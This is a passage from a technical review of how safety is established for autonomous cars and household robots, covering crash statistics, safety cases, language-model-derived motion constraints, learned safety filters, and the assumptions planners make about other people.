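To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the human average, its owner needs a distance over which a fleet at the human average would have had at most a 5% chance of no deaths. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

To claim a death rate no higher than the human average, autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To claim half that rate, they would need 550 million miles without a death. To claim the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour.

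The calculation allows no deaths, so even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of meeting the requirement over 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, because a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of at most one death over that distance.

Comparing a fleet's death rate with the national average also requires deciding which deaths count. Suppose a speeding driver dies after hitting an empty robotaxi that was waiting at a red light. A fleet operator who used RSS would not count the death against the robotaxi. But the national average includes deaths in which one driver was blameless, so leaving such deaths out of only the fleet's count would make the fleet look safer than it is.

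One way to learn faster is to count less serious events. For this purpose, the European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators that cover near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that researchers tested candidate indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means that it indicated more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

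That is useful for monitoring, but the result comes from human drivers. A machine that always keeps its distance may crash for reasons that rarely make human drivers crash, such as mistaking a cyclist for a road sign. A fleet could then improve on the indicator without becoming safer.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most detailed comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the company's driving without a person at the wheel through January 2025. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage comes from Waymo. The human benchmark uses crash data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

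At the national average rate, human drivers would be expected to have 0.62 deaths in 56.7 million miles, which leaves a 54% chance of none. Kusano and colleagues therefore compared crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was lower on all three measures, by more than chance would explain.

The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer of these crashes with an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). The fleet has driven much farther since, but comparing deaths would still require several hundred million miles.

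This is strong evidence that the cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operated. It does not directly show that they drove as well as a competent and careful person, because the benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk ones. The crash records also differ, because driverless-car companies must report even small crashes, while police never hear of many minor crashes between human drivers. This difference matters less for serious crashes, but there are fewer of them to compare.

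The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. A company that moves its taxis from sunny cities to snowy ones, or from streets to motorways, cannot assume the same percentages will hold.

### Averages and negligent driving

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the main author of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. He has long argued that these vehicles must do more than beat the average human driver to be safe enough. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he objects that a good average can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

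Suppose human drivers injure 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians over some distance, and an automated fleet injures 30 occupants and 45 pedestrians over the same distance. The total falls from 100 to 75, so the fleet lowers the overall risk and satisfies the EU's definition. But injuries rise by 50% among pedestrians, who don't get the benefit of riding in the cars.

Kusano and colleagues can answer this objection for broad groups. Across 11 crash types, they found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any type. For small groups, there are too few data to answer it. If human drivers injured one wheelchair user per 100 million miles, the expected number over 56.7 million miles would be about half a case, too few to tell whether an automated fleet had doubled the risk.

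Koopman also objects to using a good record to excuse particular acts. Courts do not forgive a driver who runs a red light and injures someone just because the driver had gone twenty years without a crash, and he sees no reason to treat a computer more leniently. With the legal scholar William Widen, he argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that definitions of safety should cover legal and ethical constraints as well as the reduction of risk from identified hazards.

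American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The company pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but also accepted that the cars should behave better. Illegal passes that injure nobody don't appear in injury statistics, so a crash comparison would have missed the problem until a car hit a child.

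Developers can reply that they do not rely on averages alone. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, describes a safety case that separately addresses hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and that the company updates as it learns more. As described, this meets much of what Koopman asks for. But most of the evidence in a safety case belongs to the company, so outsiders cannot check it as they can check a crash rate from public reports. An audit by an authority, as the UN rules envisage, would help only if the auditors could see that evidence and had the expertise to question it.

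### New software and old evidence

A fleet can receive new software overnight, so its driving can change much faster than a person's. Suppose a company has driven 275 million miles without a death, split evenly across ten versions of its software. The latest version has driven 27.5 million of those miles. From that version's record alone, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human average.

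Resetting the mile count after every update would be too strict, since most updates change little and a company can test the new version on old recordings and in simulation. It would also discourage companies from fixing known faults. But to count miles driven by earlier versions, the company has to argue that the update didn't introduce a new danger, and the strength of the statistics then depends on that argument.

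Such arguments are harder to make for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to the choice of manoeuvre. Retraining the model to fix one behaviour may alter others, and there is no separate braking module that engineers can inspect to show that braking is unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. Japan was concerned that outsiders cannot see how the systems reach decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

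### Arguments written to persuade

The manufacturer writes the safety case and wants to sell the car, so it has a reason to look for evidence in its own favour, which can have fatal consequences. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

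The Nimrod safety case was a bad one, and the review explains how to write better ones. But a bad case can look much like a good one to a reviewer who reads only what its writers chose to include. A formula leaves less room for this kind of persuasion, because anyone can recompute the 35 m gap, and a manufacturer who wants it shorter has to change a number that others can see.

Reviewers can discourage one-sided arguments by asking for the evidence that would count against each claim. For the rear car, they could ask for brake tests on the oldest cars with the most worn tyres, and for records of every time the sensors lost the vehicle in front. They could also have the manufacturer state in advance which events on the road would prove a claim wrong. If the manufacturer claims that all its cars brake at 4 m/s² or more, it would have to reopen the case after a single recorded emergency stop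 at 3 m/s² on a dry road, even if nobody was hurt.

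## Safety that depends on context and meaning

A safety case for a car's brakes can state in metres what the car must not do. Such limits are harder to state for a household robot, because it can do harm without hitting anything. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who can choke on it even if the robot moves slowly and touches nobody.

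Some researchers argue that limits on collisions and force no longer cover everything robots can do wrong, now that engineers want one machine to cook, clean and make repairs. Those limits address physical safety, which means avoiding a set of unsafe physical states. Semantic safety concerns harms that a robot can recognise only if it knows what objects are and how people use them. For example, a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. Someone who asks it to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, though they are unlikely to say so.

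Sinha and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two kinds of safety. They describe a spectrum with two axes: how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes before the harm.

| Act | Dependence on context | Delay before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging an arm into someone's face | Low | None |
| Handing over an uncut blueberry | High, since an adult can eat it safely | Seconds or minutes |
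| Leaving a blanket on a space heater | High, since the heater may be unplugged | Minutes or hours |
| Leaving the lid of a jar loose | High, since it depends on how someone next picks up the jar | Hours or days |

The methods for physical safety start from a state, such as the gap between the two cars and their speeds in the car-following scene. For the blueberry, the state would have to include the child's age, whether the berry is cut, and whether the child is likely to eat it. A camera can't detect some relevant facts, such as an allergy. Delayed harm also makes the dynamics harder to specify, because a model of the blanket must predict whether somebody will switch on the heater after the robot has left the room. Sinha and colleagues think such a state space would be extremely challenging to define and that nobody could list all the constraints.

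### From an instruction to a speed limit

Engineers can keep their existing barrier functions and safety filters and use a language model to propose the constraints. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a robot arm. The language model can infer from the objects present, without being instructed, that the arm should not move a full cup over a laptop, and the system turns that rule into a limit on the arm's motion.

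The system first builds a map from 50 to 200 pictures with depth measurements. It divides the scene into objects, represents each as a cloud of points in space, and gives each the best-fitting label from a list of categories. One cloud on the desk gets the label "laptop".

The program then tells the language model what the robot is holding and asks, for each object in turn, which spatial relationships would be unsafe, whether the arm needs extra caution nearby, and whether the arm may rotate what it holds. If the robot is holding a cup of water and the object is a laptop, the answers are (laptop, above), (laptop, caution) and "constrained rotation". The robot may move a dry sponge over the laptop freely.

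Next, the word "above" has to become a region. The program copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy out of the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. In coordinates centred on the shape, its formula is

g = (|x/a|^p + |y/b|^p)^(q/p) + |z/c|^q,

where a, b and c set its size and p and q determine how box-like it is. The gripper is outside the region when g is greater than 1, so h = g − 1 is a barrier function.

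The last step limits the gripper's motion. Suppose that p = q = 2 and a = 20 cm, and that the gripper approaches the region directly from the side, level with its centre. Then h = (x/a)² − 1, and the barrier condition limits the approach speed to

α(h) · a² / (2x).

Brunke and colleagues demonstrated caution by changing α(h) from h² to h²/4. In this example, the limits would be as follows.

| Distance from the region | Ordinary speed limit | Speed limit with caution |
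|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 45 cm/s | 11 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

The limit on rotation is weaker because Brunke and colleagues turned it into a penalty in the filter's optimisation problem, to reduce the chance that the problem would have no solution. The filter may therefore tilt the cup if this helps satisfy the other constraints.

An error can enter at every step.

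| Step | Possible error | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the cup | The program takes a full, opaque cup for an empty one and sets no constraint | The arm avoids collisions |
| Labelling the laptop | A closed laptop gets the label "tray" | The arm doesn't hit the "tray" |
| Choosing the relationship | The language model leaves out "above" | The arm obeys the other constraints |
| Building the region | Somebody moves the laptop after the robot has mapped the desk | The gripper stays out of the old region |
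| Limiting the motion | The arm overshoots its commanded speed | The gripper stays out only if the region has a large enough margin |

The barrier function theorem is correct in every row, but it only relates the gripper to a region the program has drawn. Even without these errors, a sudden stop could throw water sideways onto the laptop, because the equations describe the arm but not the water.

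### Testing the proposed constraints

Brunke and colleagues tested the system with people steering the arm by remote control. They combined three scenes with different held objects and recorded 40 movements for each method. The table gives the average share of time the arm violated a constraint in four of the eight combinations.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
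|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in the other four combinations either. The arm therefore stayed within the constraints the system had generated, but those constraints could still have been wrong. Brunke and colleagues checked this separately against more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked the language model, GPT-4o, about one relationship at a time, it found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of its proposals were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. They had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Unnecessary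 constraints are better than missing ones, but too many could leave the arm with no permitted route.

A robot that enters an unknown building has no finished map. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) therefore use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to propose constraints while the robot drives. When the model finds a wet-floor sign, it can mark the area around the sign as unsafe. The program projects the marked pixels onto a grid of the floor and counts how often it has observed each cell as safe or unsafe. A cell with 18 safe and 2 unsafe observations has an estimated 90% chance of being safe, and the robot may enter if this exceeds a set threshold.

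Their safety argument assumes that the robot detects each hazard before reaching it. If the robot recognises the wet floor only once its wheels are on it, the robot is already outside the safe set. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for missed detections with a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on how likely the robot is to detect a hazard at each distance and direction. They report that their system prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that didn't reason about context.

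Engineers can also use the language model before the robot starts work and leave it out of the running system. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use one to turn ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, into a rule for a robot working near people:

distance ≥ v · T + 1.5 · b,

where v is the highest relative speed, T the delay before the stop signal and b the robot's maximum braking distance. With v = 2 m/s, T = 0.1 s and b = 0.3 m, the required distance is 0.65 m. Engineers can check the rule in advance, and an ordinary program applies it. A rule fixed in advance can't respond to a wet-floor sign that nobody planned for, though.

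### Reachability in a learned representation

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define as a region of the state space. If a robot sharply lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets will spill, but a formula for this would need the position of every sweet and the stiffness of the bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn the state, the dynamics and the failure set from data instead of writing such a formula.

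An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A second network predicts how z will change after each action, and the two together form a world model. People then label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin l(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failures. With these parts in place, reachability analysis uses nearly the same formula as for the car and the wall:

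V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of E[V(next z)] }.

The earlier formula took the worst disturbance, but this one averages over the predicted next states, so it is less cautious. Nakamura and colleagues mention CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, as an alternative. In one of their tests z has 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so another neural network learns to approximate V by trying actions inside the world model. The filter overrides an action if the predicted value of V after that action is too low.

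The method was tested on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The unfiltered controller received a penalty in training whenever a red block fell, but it learned to lift the green block even when this knocked a red one over. Each method, including a competing one called SQRL that estimates the risk of failure, had 50 trials.

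| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller without a filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Filter based on learned reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier identified the problem only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over.

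Nakamura and colleagues also used a real robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations with spills. A controller trained to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 trials, and in 3 of those it spilled only one. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model couldn't predict how these stiffer bags would move.

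Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no formal guarantee in practice, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation to V can all be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that such filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. The encoder can also discard information that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can then be encoded as the same latent state. If the encoder drops the water level, for instance, the filter must treat a full cup and an empty one alike.

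Nakamura and colleagues also must recompute V for every new constraint. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one filter that receives the constraint as a sentence along with the images, so V for the same desk can differ depending on whether the user has mentioned the laptop. They report fewer violations in simulated tasks, but only partial transfer to constraints not used in training.

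### Contracts checked before a task

A robot can also check a command before moving. Obi and colleagues' program SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the user's circumstances. The program matches each hazard to a template written by people, then applies fixed rules to decide whether to authorise the command, ask a question or refuse. It refuses commands with severe, unpreventable hazards.

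For an authorised command, the templates supply a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions stop the robot immediately. A contract for the cup might require that the cup is never above the laptop (an invariant) and that the table is clear before the robot puts the cup down (a guard), and it might stop the robot if somebody's hand is in the way (an abort condition). The program works through the proposed plan symbolically and checks the conditions before and after each action. A monitor checks them again while the robot works.

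In the cup example, this check could miss the danger if a single action carries the cup from the left of the laptop to the right. The invariant holds before and after the action, but the arm may still pass over the laptop in between, so the robot also needs a filter that limits the arm's path.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two other safety programs, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models used on their own. The benchmark had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too ambiguous to judge without more information.

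| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | cannot ask |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

SafeGate had the best combination of results on safe and unsafe commands. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, which shows with 95% confidence only that it would authorise fewer than about 3% of similar ones. Of the three methods that can ask for clarification, SafeGate did worst on ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues say it could resolve some of these by reasoning, and that its deferral needs more work. They created both the benchmark and the first templates, so hazards they didn't think of could produce worse results. The benchmark tested only the decision to accept a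 command. They report that monitoring the contracts was useful on a real robot, but give no numbers.

### One set of methods or two

Sinha and colleagues leave open whether physical and semantic safety will need separate techniques. A test by Nakamura and colleagues supports keeping exact methods when engineers can measure a system's state and trust the equations that describe it. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle from 250 starting positions, and an exact controller could avoid it from all of them. A filter that learned from images succeeded from 240. A learned filter that knew the car's true position and heading succeeded from 246, so most of the shortfall came from learning the state from images.

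The argument for a unified approach is that one action can involve both kinds of hazard. An arm carrying a cup of water could hit the laptop, spill water on it, or brush the screen and tip the cup over. With separate methods, somebody has to decide which one handles the third case. Learned reachability can handle all three if the training images include them.

The two kinds of safety already share much of their mathematics. Brunke and colleagues enforce semantic constraints with ordinary barrier functions, and Nakamura and colleagues adapt the ordinary reachability formula. The methods differ mainly in where the state and the failure set come from, which affects how far anyone can trust them. This is a stronger reason to use separate sources of evidence than to use separate control methods.

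### Safety inside or outside the model

A related disagreement is about robots controlled by foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. Developers can use human feedback or written principles to train such a model to act safely. A well-trained model might carry the cup around the laptop from the start, whereas a filter may only stop the arm at the edge of the forbidden region. Training might also help with hazards that nobody has written a rule for.

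*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a well-trained model can fail in an unfamiliar situation, with nothing outside it to stop the action. The paper proposes guardrails that the model cannot bypass. One module monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements. A decision gate sends unsuitable plans back, and an action gate filters the commands to the motors. Engineers can test and update each module separately. The paper also argues that guardrails should account for whether people feel safe, which a collision filter does not address.

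Tabbara and colleagues give some evidence for using an outside filter. They found that adding a safety constraint to a current robot model's instructions can have little effect on its actions. They also note that models trained by imitation may not learn to handle risky situations that are missing from the demonstrations. Better training could reduce both problems, so this evidence supports outside filters for current robots more than it supports the claim that robots will always need them.

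Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatched representations or timing between modules can also cause unsafe behaviour that neither module would produce alone. Suppose somebody puts a laptop on the desk while the arm is moving at 30 cm/s, and the language model takes two seconds to propose a constraint. The arm travels 60 cm in that time, and the action gate has no constraint that would stop it. Sinha and colleagues treat guardrails as a final layer that complements safe design, and they want developers to consider safety from data collection onwards.

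Guardrails against semantic hazards often depend on foundation models. If the same model plans the task and checks the plan, it may mistake a laptop for a tray both times. A manufacturer can use different models or sensors for planning and checking, but it would then need evidence that they rarely fail together, as Mobileye does for its three perception systems.

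## Disagreement over what to assume about other people

A car controls only its own brakes and steering, so any guarantee that it will avoid collisions depends on an assumption about how other people will behave. The methods for setting a safe gap make different assumptions, and their proofs can't show which assumption is right, because each proof has its own assumption as a premise.

Designers have taken four main approaches to what a car should assume about other people. The car can allow for anything they could physically do, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable. It can also rely on them to do their proper share of avoiding a collision, or act on what a learned model predicts they will do. In the two-car scene, where both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second, the four approaches could lead to these gaps.

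| What the rear car allows for | Front car's hardest stop | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | Stops dead against a stationary lorry | 60 m |
| Anything reasonably foreseeable | 8 m/s² | 35 m |
| A front driver who does a proper share by braking gently when followed closely | 4 m/s² | 10 m |
| The most likely behaviour, as a learned model might predict it | 2 m/s² | 0.5 m |

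A lane of 5 m cars would carry about 1,100 cars an hour with the 60 m gap and 1,800 with the 35 m gap. Shorter gaps let more cars through, but the rear car crashes if the front driver brakes harder than the designer assumed.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that allows for everything people could physically do may be unable to move in a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied a version of this difficulty called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

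An obvious explanation is that the robot's predictions are too uncertain. A simple prediction of a pedestrian's position becomes less precise with every second into the future, and the possible positions of a dozen pedestrians may soon cover the whole floor. Many engineers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more accurately.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions of this kind can't solve the problem. In his analysis, the robot chooses the path r with the lowest expected cost,

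E[c(r, f₁, …, f_n)],

where f₁ to f_n are the paths of n people and c penalises long routes and collisions. If the robot knew all these paths exactly, the cost would simply be c(r, f₁, …, f_n). But each additional person would still take up some of the floor, so the cost of the best remaining path would rise as the crowd grew. Uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse.

Suppose two people, each 50 cm wide, walk side by side down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, towards a robot 60 cm wide. They leave 50 cm free on each side, so if the robot treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through, however accurately it predicts them. If both people moved 10 cm to the same side, the robot would fit. People make such adjustments for one another all the time, but this robot's predictions leave out any they would make for it.

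*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that a robot needs a model of cooperation even if it predicts each person perfectly. Without one, it chooses a highly evasive manoeuvre. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. The problem therefore affects learned predictions as well as worst-case planning, if the model leaves out how people would respond to the robot.

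The robot could instead assume that everybody will get out of its way, but Trautman rejects this as overaggressive and potentially dangerous. He treats the robot as one more pedestrian and predicts everyone's paths together. The probability of a combination of paths is proportional to the probability of each path on its own, multiplied by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

1 − k · exp(−d²/(2s²)).

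Here d is the distance between the two, s sets how much room they keep, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With k = 0.99 and s = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.13 at a distance of 25 cm and 0.87 at 1 m. Combinations of paths in which people and the robot nearly touch therefore become improbable, and those in which everyone shifts slightly become more likely. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates. If somebody doesn't make room, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around them.

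Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this planner in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. They completed 488 runs in about three months, using several planners and human remote control. An operator stayed within a few metres to stop the robot in an emergency. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot couldn't get through without a collision.

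*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reports that 63.5% of the 126 runs with a noncooperative planner were unsafe, compared with 19.4% of the 108 runs with the best cooperative planner. Part of this difference arises because the noncooperative planner faced dense crowds more often, with 58 runs in the four densest groups of crowds compared with 21 for the cooperative planner. If the cooperative planner had met the same mix of crowds and kept its failure rate in each group, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still about half the noncooperative rate. In the two densest groups, above roughly 0.8 people per square metre, both planners nearly always failed.

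Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. People may make more room for an accompanied robot than for one on its own. The trial is good evidence that a model of cooperation helps, but weaker evidence of how much people would cooperate with an unaccompanied robot.

A milder form of freezing can occur in sparser traffic. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that creeps across an intersection. The car may never hit anyone, but it delays the drivers behind it, who may also misjudge what it will do next.

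### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

A designer can reduce freezing by ignoring behaviour that is possible but far-fetched. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that designers of automated driving systems have to consider. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains the standard's method and applies it to recorded traffic.

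The method begins with a simple scenario, such as driving behind another car. The designer lists the ways in which the other road user could move closer to the automated car, and then sets a bound on each. Behind another car, only its deceleration matters:

deceleration of the car in front ≤ β_max.

If a pedestrian is walking beside the road, the designer instead needs bounds on the pedestrian's sideways speed and acceleration. The automated car then plans for any movement within those bounds. The safe distance in RSS depends on the same kind of bound.

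Certad and colleagues consider a behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. They set no minimum rate. A front car that stops dead after hitting a lorry might well qualify, since such crashes happen and their rate could be measured.

Hasuo cites example values for RSS that match those used earlier for the two cars, including 8 m/s² for the front car's hardest braking, except that the response time is 0.3 s instead of 0.5 s. The values are meant to reflect traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicles. At 20 m/s, the shorter response time reduces the safe distance from 40.4 m to 34.1 m.

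Certad and colleagues wanted to take such bounds from real traffic and knew of no earlier attempt. They used nearly three hours of drone recordings of 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four scenarios, and took the most extreme value it found as the bound.

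| Behaviour | Bound | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in front brakes | 2.01 m/s² | 328 |
| A cyclist in front brakes | 2.46 m/s² | 132 |
| A vehicle behind accelerates | 2.66 m/s² | 352 |
| A pedestrian beside the car drifts towards it | 0.22 m/s | 4,416 |
| A pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing | 8.24 m/s | 1,464 |

The first bound is a quarter of the 8 m/s² in Hasuo's example. In the two-car scene, it would allow a gap of half a metre. It is also too low for the RSS distance formula, which works only if the front car can brake harder than the rear car's minimum. Putting 2.01 m/s² into the formula, with 4 m/s² for the rear car, would give a safe distance of zero.

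The recordings can't justify such a low bound. If emergency stops occurred independently in 0.9% of cases, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 328 cases. Their absence therefore doesn't show that they are too rare to matter, and a longer recording would probably include harder braking. The largest observed value is better treated as a minimum for the bound, because anything that has already happened is foreseeable.

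A maximum is also sensitive to errors. A pedestrian speed of 8.24 m/s is almost 30 km/h, which is possible for a sprinter but could also be a tracking error. Relying on the 0.22 m/s bound requires knowing already that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, because the bound comes from a scenario in which the paths of the car and the pedestrian are not expected to cross. Pedestrians who step into the road belong to another scenario.

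Researchers can also choose parameters by testing them in simulation. Certad and colleagues describe a study by Rodionova and colleagues that explored RSS parameters in the driving simulator CARLA and found that assertive driving was the most useful while staying within the safety limits. But that result depends on how the simulated drivers behave, so it can't replace measurements of real drivers.

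### Worst-case, even and learned shares in 120 scenes

Cosner and colleagues compared three filters, each with a different assumption about other drivers. The worst-case filter allowed for anything other drivers could do. The second split the work of avoiding a collision evenly between each pair of cars, and the third divided it in shares learned from recorded driving in Boston.

They tested each filter on 20 minutes of simulated driving, split into 120 ten-second scenes. The scenes came from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. A learned traffic model called BITS simulated human-like driving in them. To give the filters something to correct, they added 1 m/s² to the acceleration that BITS chose for the automated car. They also checked how often recorded human driving violated each filter's constraint.

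| Measure | Worst case | Even shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Recorded human driving that broke the constraint | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance metric | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

Cosner and colleagues conclude that learned shares of responsibility give the best trade-off between safety and performance. Learned shares match the worst-case filter on safety violations, and the car travels 6% farther and spends about a third as much time off the road.

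The evidence that learned shares are safer than even shares is very thin. If the percentages count scenes with a violation, the 0.833% for learned shares is one scene in 120, and the 2.50% for even shares is three. If both filters were equally safe, four violations would still split three to one or more unevenly about 60% of the time. One violation in 120 scenes is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 4.6%. The case for learning the shares depends largely on this difference of two scenes, because on the other measures even shares did almost as well or slightly better, and they agreed more closely with recorded human driving.

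The test gives stronger evidence about the drawbacks of worst-case planning. Human drivers broke the worst-case constraint in 44% of the validation data, so a car that obeyed it would often have to drive differently from the people around it. The car also spent about two and a half times as long off the road with the worst-case filter as with the even split, though the table doesn't show why. The car may have swerved off the road to avoid other cars, much as Trautman's robot ran into a wall trying to avoid people.

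The worst-case filter still had a safety violation, which its theory is supposed to rule out. One likely reason is that all three filters could relax their constraints when no control satisfied them. The test therefore compares three practical controllers and can't show how safe a strict worst-case guarantee would be. It also can't show how real drivers would respond to any of the filters.

### Trusting a learned prediction

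Some controllers use a learned model of human drivers to predict how others will respond to the car, then choose the action with the best predicted result. They can avoid freezing if the model predicts that other drivers will make room. But if it overestimates how readily they will do so, the car may pull into a gap that doesn't open.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tested a driver model copied from one of the first interaction-aware controllers. The model assumes that drivers balance four aims: keeping their preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. It learns the weight of each aim from a driver's recorded movements.

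One study trained a separate simulated driver on each of 5,581 lane changes to the left, taken from drone recordings of German motorways. Training failed for 2,302 of them. The study then placed the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers back in the same situations with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
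| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The model predicted poorly even under such favourable conditions. A neural network trained on more data may predict much better, so these results are not evidence against learning in general.

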